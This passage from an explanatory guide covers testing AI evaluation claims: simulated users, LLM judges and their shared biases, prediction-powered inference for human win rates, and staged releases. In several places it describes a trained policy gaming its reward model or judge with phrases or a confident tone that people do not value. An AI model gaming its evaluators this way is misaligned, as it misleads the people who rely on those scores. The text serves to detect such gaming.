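People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms when they described the case, and some failed to pick out the right suggestion when the model made it. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor simulated patients predicted these failures.

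A better model may hardly help when so much is lost in the conversation. If people identify a relevant condition about 36% as often as the model does alone, and that ratio holds, raising the model's own accuracy by five percentage points helps fewer than two more people in a hundred. Making the advice easier to follow could help far more. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a reply to someone who feels dizzy that contains relevant medical facts but doesn't make clear what to do now.

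The study used written scenarios instead of participants' own illnesses, and its models are now old. People might describe their own symptoms more fully, and newer models may ask better questions. Testing the model alone on a complete description of the case can't show whether either is true.

Developers continue to use simulated patients because they are cheap and can cover many languages and situations. In *SIM-UT*, Munns, Meyer and colleagues (2026) tested health chatbots for India, South Africa and Kenya on more than 5,000 simulated conversation turns, and recommended such tests as standard practice. These tests can reveal dangerous replies before any patient sees them. But a simulated patient who describes symptoms clearly and follows good advice will make a chatbot look more useful than it is.

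Simulated users may be better at predicting engagement. On 130 comparisons, Li and colleagues' measure of agreement with A/B tests rose from 68% to 82% when a simulated user continued each conversation for three turns, then fell to 76% after eight turns. On a larger set of 218, three turns added only 6.6 points, with a range of −6.7 to 23.7, so the benefit is uncertain.

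## How can one test whether a particular gain is real?

The team can check the summariser's gain of 0.20 in five ways. It should start with the check that takes the least effort, because a gain that fails an early check may not be worth testing further.

| Check | Inference it tests | Result that would reject the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score fresh posts after choosing the checkpoint | From 100 posts to all posts of that kind, and to other inputs if some prompts come from real use | Reward hardly rises |
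| Use an independent judge | From reward to human judgment | The judge doesn't prefer the new summaries |
| Compare summaries of equal length | From reward to human judgment | The preference disappears |
| Have people compare summaries blind | From reward to human judgment | People don't prefer the new summaries |
| Release the new version to a random group of users | From human judgment to results in use | Users' results don't improve |

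Before seeing any results, the team should decide the smallest gain worth having, perhaps 0.10 in reward or a win rate of 52%. The gain fails a check if the whole 95% confidence interval lies below that value. A statistically insignificant result is not enough to reject the gain, because a test with 100 human comparisons would usually miss a true win rate of 54%.

### Fresh posts

Luck may have helped the chosen checkpoint win, so the team should compare it with the old version again on posts that weren't used to choose it. With 2,000 such posts, the standard error is 0.022. A measured gain of 0.03 would have a confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.07, which rules out a gain of 0.10. The interval for a measured gain of 0.18 would be well above zero.

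If people will use the summariser on customer complaints, the team should also score summaries of a sample of complaints. If the gain is much smaller there, some of the later human comparisons should use complaints, to find out whether the policy improved less on them or the reward model scores their summaries inaccurately.

### An independent judge

Another language model can then compare the old and new summaries. It should judge each pair in both orders, because most of the judges tested in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) favoured whichever answer came first.

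If the judge has no preference, the gain may consist mostly of the reward model's own errors, though a weak judge can also miss a real improvement. A preference for the new summaries is harder to interpret, because the judge and the reward model may make the same mistakes. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and the reward model's error has a variance of 0.5, half of it shared with the judge. If everything follows a bell curve, the expected gain of 0.20 splits in proportion to the variances:

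$$0.20 = \underbrace{0.133}_{\text{quality}} + \underbrace{0.033}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{0.033}_{\text{reward model's own error}}$$

On the same scale, the judge would measure a gain of about 0.17, modestly overstating the true gain of 0.13. But if the whole gain came from a confident tone that both models overrate, the judge's scores would also show all of it.

Judges trained on similar data are likely to share errors because they learn the same associations between style and quality. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Accurate models did this more often, as did models that shared a developer or base architecture.

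Choosing a judge from another company may not help much, though. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges on several sets of preferences and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. More accurate judges didn't necessarily make more independent errors.

Adding judges therefore increases the evidence only slowly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an analysis in which nine leading judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. By the survey formula for grouped prompts, this implies an average correlation $\rho$ of about 0.44 between the judges' errors:

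$$\frac{9}{1 + 8\rho} = 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho = 0.44$$

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes.

A different type of automatic judge may have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper's results don't show whether this came from similar training, overly literal reading of the rubrics, or unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

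A team can measure how often the judge repeats the reward model's errors on pairs that people have already labelled. Suppose the reward model disagrees with people on 60 of 200 pairs, and the judge disagrees with them on a quarter of all pairs. If their errors were independent, the judge would repeat about 15 of the reward model's 60 errors. If it repeats 40, its support for the new summariser is weak evidence that the gain is real. Some shared errors are normal even when the judge is unrelated to the reward model, because both will struggle with difficult pairs and both will appear wrong when the human label is wrong.

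### Equal length

Model judges can favour longer answers that are no better (verbosity bias). *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including this one. Newer models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini were much less susceptible overall than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but none was free of bias. A second judge could therefore favour the new summariser for the same bad reason as the reward model.

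To test for this, the team can have both versions write several summaries of each post, pick the old and new summaries closest in length, and give those to the judge. This requires more summaries than the previous check. It also works badly if the two versions' lengths barely overlap, since the matched summaries will then be unusual for at least one version. The team could instead use the statistical adjustment that Stiennon and colleagues used, but it assumes that length affects preferences in a particular way.

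If the new version wins 54% of ordinary comparisons but only 50% when the summaries are of equal length, length probably explains the preference. The longer summaries may still be more useful, but the team could perhaps have got the same benefit by asking the old version to write more. The team can test this by giving the old version that instruction and comparing it with the new one.

### Blind human comparisons

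Human comparisons directly test whether people prefer the summaries from the version with the higher reward. The team should choose the posts at random, hide which version wrote each summary, and randomise the order. Ideally, the labellers should be people whose choices didn't train the reward model. Choosing posts because the summaries look interesting, or because the automatic judges disagree about them, would give a win rate that applies only to those posts.

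Detecting a true win rate of 54% takes about 1,225 human comparisons, but automatic scores can reduce this number. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which an LLM judge scores a large set of outputs and people label a small one. The judge's average alone is biased, partly because judges tend to avoid extreme ratings, and the human average alone is noisy. One way to combine them is to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and use those error rates to calculate the true rate. Another is to measure the judge's average error on the small set and subtract it from the judge's average on the large set.

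For the second method, let $h$ be a person's vote (1 for the new summary, 0 for the old one) and $f$ the judge's vote on the same pair. The team has votes from both on $n$ random posts, and only the judge's votes on $N$ others. The estimated human win rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - f_i)$$

Suppose the judge prefers the new summary in 58% of 5,000 posts. On another 300 posts, which people also labelled, the judge prefers it 59% of the time and people prefer it 53% of the time. The estimate of how often people would prefer it is then 58 + (53 − 59) = 52%. Including the labelled posts in the first average makes almost no difference when $N$ (here 5,000) is much larger than $n$ (here 300).

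The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is wrong, because the judge's expected score cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta] = \mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[h] - \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}[h]$$

If a bias makes the judge favour the new version 10 points too often, the first average rises by 10 points and the correction falls by 10. The two averages come from different posts, so they are independent and their variances add:

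$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(h-f)}{n}$$

The first term is tiny when the judge has scored thousands of posts, but the second is small only if the judge's errors vary little from post to post.

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), from which the method takes its name, extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities without assuming anything about how the predictions are made.

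Used this way, a mediocre judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge and a person disagree on 30% of pairs, $h - f$ is 1 or −1 on those pairs and 0 on the rest, so its variance is about 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the human votes alone. In the example, the standard error would be 3.2 percentage points with the judge and 2.9 without it.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge a weight $\lambda$:

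$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h_n + \lambda(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar h_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are the averages on the labelled posts, and $\bar f_N$ is the judge's average on the others. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. A weight of 1 gives the previous formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The variance is lowest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(h,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\text{Var}(h)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right)$$

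where $\rho$ is now the correlation between $h$ and $f$. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.4 and the best weight about 0.38. The estimate becomes 52.6%, with a standard error of 2.7 points. With enough labels to estimate the weight well, the result is never less precise than using human votes alone.

### How many labels does this save?

With unlimited judge scores, $n/N$ is close to zero and the share of labels saved is $\rho^2$. The table applies this to the 1,225 comparisons and gives the agreement rate for each correlation, assuming people and the judge each prefer the new summary about half the time.

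| Correlation | Agreement with a person | Labels saved | Labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 9% | 1,115 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 919 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64% | 441 |

The last row is probably unattainable for summaries. Pairs of labellers in the Reddit experiment agreed at most 71% of the time, so hardly any judge could match a single labeller's votes 90% of the time.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, found that combining automatic scores with human judgments saved little in practice. They used the automatic score as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that helps to estimate another. They collected about 10,000 human judgments of news summaries and answers to questions and combined them with ROUGE and similar metrics, which reduced the cost by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no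 other unbiased method using the same metric could guarantee a lower variance without further assumptions.

Noise in the human ratings was a large part of the problem. Let $\rho_q$ be the metric's correlation with the average rating that a summary would get from many people, and $\gamma$ the variance among people rating the same summary divided by the variance of those averages. The formula from Chaganty and colleagues then gives

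$$\text{share saved} = \frac{\rho_q^2}{1+\gamma}$$

For ratings of overall quality, $\gamma$ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric could reduce the number of labels needed by only half. The researchers estimated that the existing metrics would have reduced it by 30% to 41% if the ratings had no noise.

Asking people to edit each summary, and measuring how much they changed, lowered $\gamma$ to 0.36 but cost about \$0.40 per summary, compared with \$0.15 for ratings. Relative to how much the summaries differed on each measure, ratings still gave more precision per dollar. The two methods measure slightly different things, and the summarisation ratings covered only language quality, not whether a summary included the right information.

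Newer judges do somewhat better:

| Study | Task | Automatic scorer | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaganty and colleagues | Summaries and answers | ROUGE and similar metrics | 7–13% |
| Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) | Chat | GPT-4 | 12% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Chat | Fine-tuned reward model | 13–25% |
| Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) | Chat | Several model judges | 17–26% |

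In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou and colleagues combined human votes with automated judgments to estimate win rates between pairs of chat models. On votes from Chatbot Arena, an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters reduced the number of human votes needed by as much as GPT-4 did. Fine-tuning another reward model on existing votes increased the saving from 8.3% to 24.8%, even though the training data excluded all votes on the model being tested. On a smaller set of human votes, the fine-tuned model saved only 12.6%. Without human votes, GPT-4 and the fine-tuned model both gave badly biased win rates.

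In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau and colleagues used the weighted method to estimate the strengths of 20 chat models from a few hundred human votes. They report that using the judges made the estimates as precise as 20% to 35% more human votes would have, which converts to the savings in the table.

These studies tested older judges on chat answers, so they don't show how many labels a current judge would save on summaries. Some judges save much less. In a test of database queries in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026), the scores of a judge with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the results of running the code, even though the judge was given the correct query. That would save 4% to 8% of the labels.

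*Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* extends the method beyond human votes. It uses a model's choices between pairs of solutions as control variates to measure the model's accuracy in mathematics more precisely. The model can sometimes pick the better of two solutions to a problem it can't solve.

A small pilot gives a team only a rough estimate of its own saving. If 100 labelled pairs give a correlation of 0.35, the 95% interval is about 0.17 to 0.51, so the true saving could be from 3% to 26%.

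### When the correction fails

The correction is valid only if the labelled posts are representative of the rest. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals may otherwise be wrong, and they provide an adjusted method for known differences between the labelled and unlabelled posts. Most methods also assume that earlier votes don't influence which pairs people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version for ranking models when earlier votes do influence that choice.

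The correction can also fail if the judge was trained on the same human votes that are used to correct it. In the extreme case, the judge memorises all 300 votes, so $h - f$ is zero on every labelled post and the correction disappears, however biased the judge is on the other 5,000. The simplest solution is to use separate votes for training and correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method that uses one small labelled set for both and gives more precise results than setting part of it aside for training.

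The team also needs new votes after it optimises the policy. Suppose that before training, people and the judge picked a version's summaries equally often, so the correction was zero. Training then teaches the policy phrases that raise its win rate with the judge by 8 points but don't appeal to people. With the old correction, the estimate would be 8 points too high, and its narrow interval would make it look precise. Votes on the new summaries would remove the bias.

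The correlation can also change from one system to another. In the Reddit experiment, the larger reward model agreed with labellers on about 70% of pairs from the imitation-trained policy, but 62% from the reward-trained one. By the formula for votes, the saving would fall from about 16% to 6%. Chaganty and colleagues found that a metric's correlation with human ratings varied considerably between systems, and that metrics trained to predict ratings carried over poorly to new systems.

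An outdated correlation doesn't bias the estimate if the votes are new, but it can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the team sets $\lambda$ to 0.8 because the correlation used to be 0.8, and the correlation has since fallen to 0.25. If the judge's votes vary as much as people's, the variance is

$$1 - 2(0.8)(0.25) + 0.8^2 = 1.24$$

times what it would be with the human votes alone. The team would do better to ignore the judge than to keep the old weight.

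### A limited release

If people prefer the new summaries, the team can give the new version to a small random group of support workers and compare their results with everyone else's. It should assign versions by worker rather than by complaint, because a worker who uses both versions may carry habits from one to the other. It should also choose the main outcome in advance, such as the share of complaints that workers handle correctly. Thumbs-up clicks would be a poor choice, as the GPT-4o update showed.

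The team rejects the gain if the release's interval for this outcome rules out any improvement worth having. Experts can check a random sample of decisions in each group while a model judge checks the rest, and the team can combine the two sets of results with the same estimator. The team needs a separate correction for each group because the judge may be more lenient towards decisions based on one version's summaries.

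A small release can detect serious harm more reliably than it can confirm a modest benefit. If workers normally mishandle 2% of complaints, about 1,100 complaints per version are enough to detect a doubling with 80% power, assuming results on different complaints are independent. Detecting a change of half a percentage point takes more than 10,000 per version.
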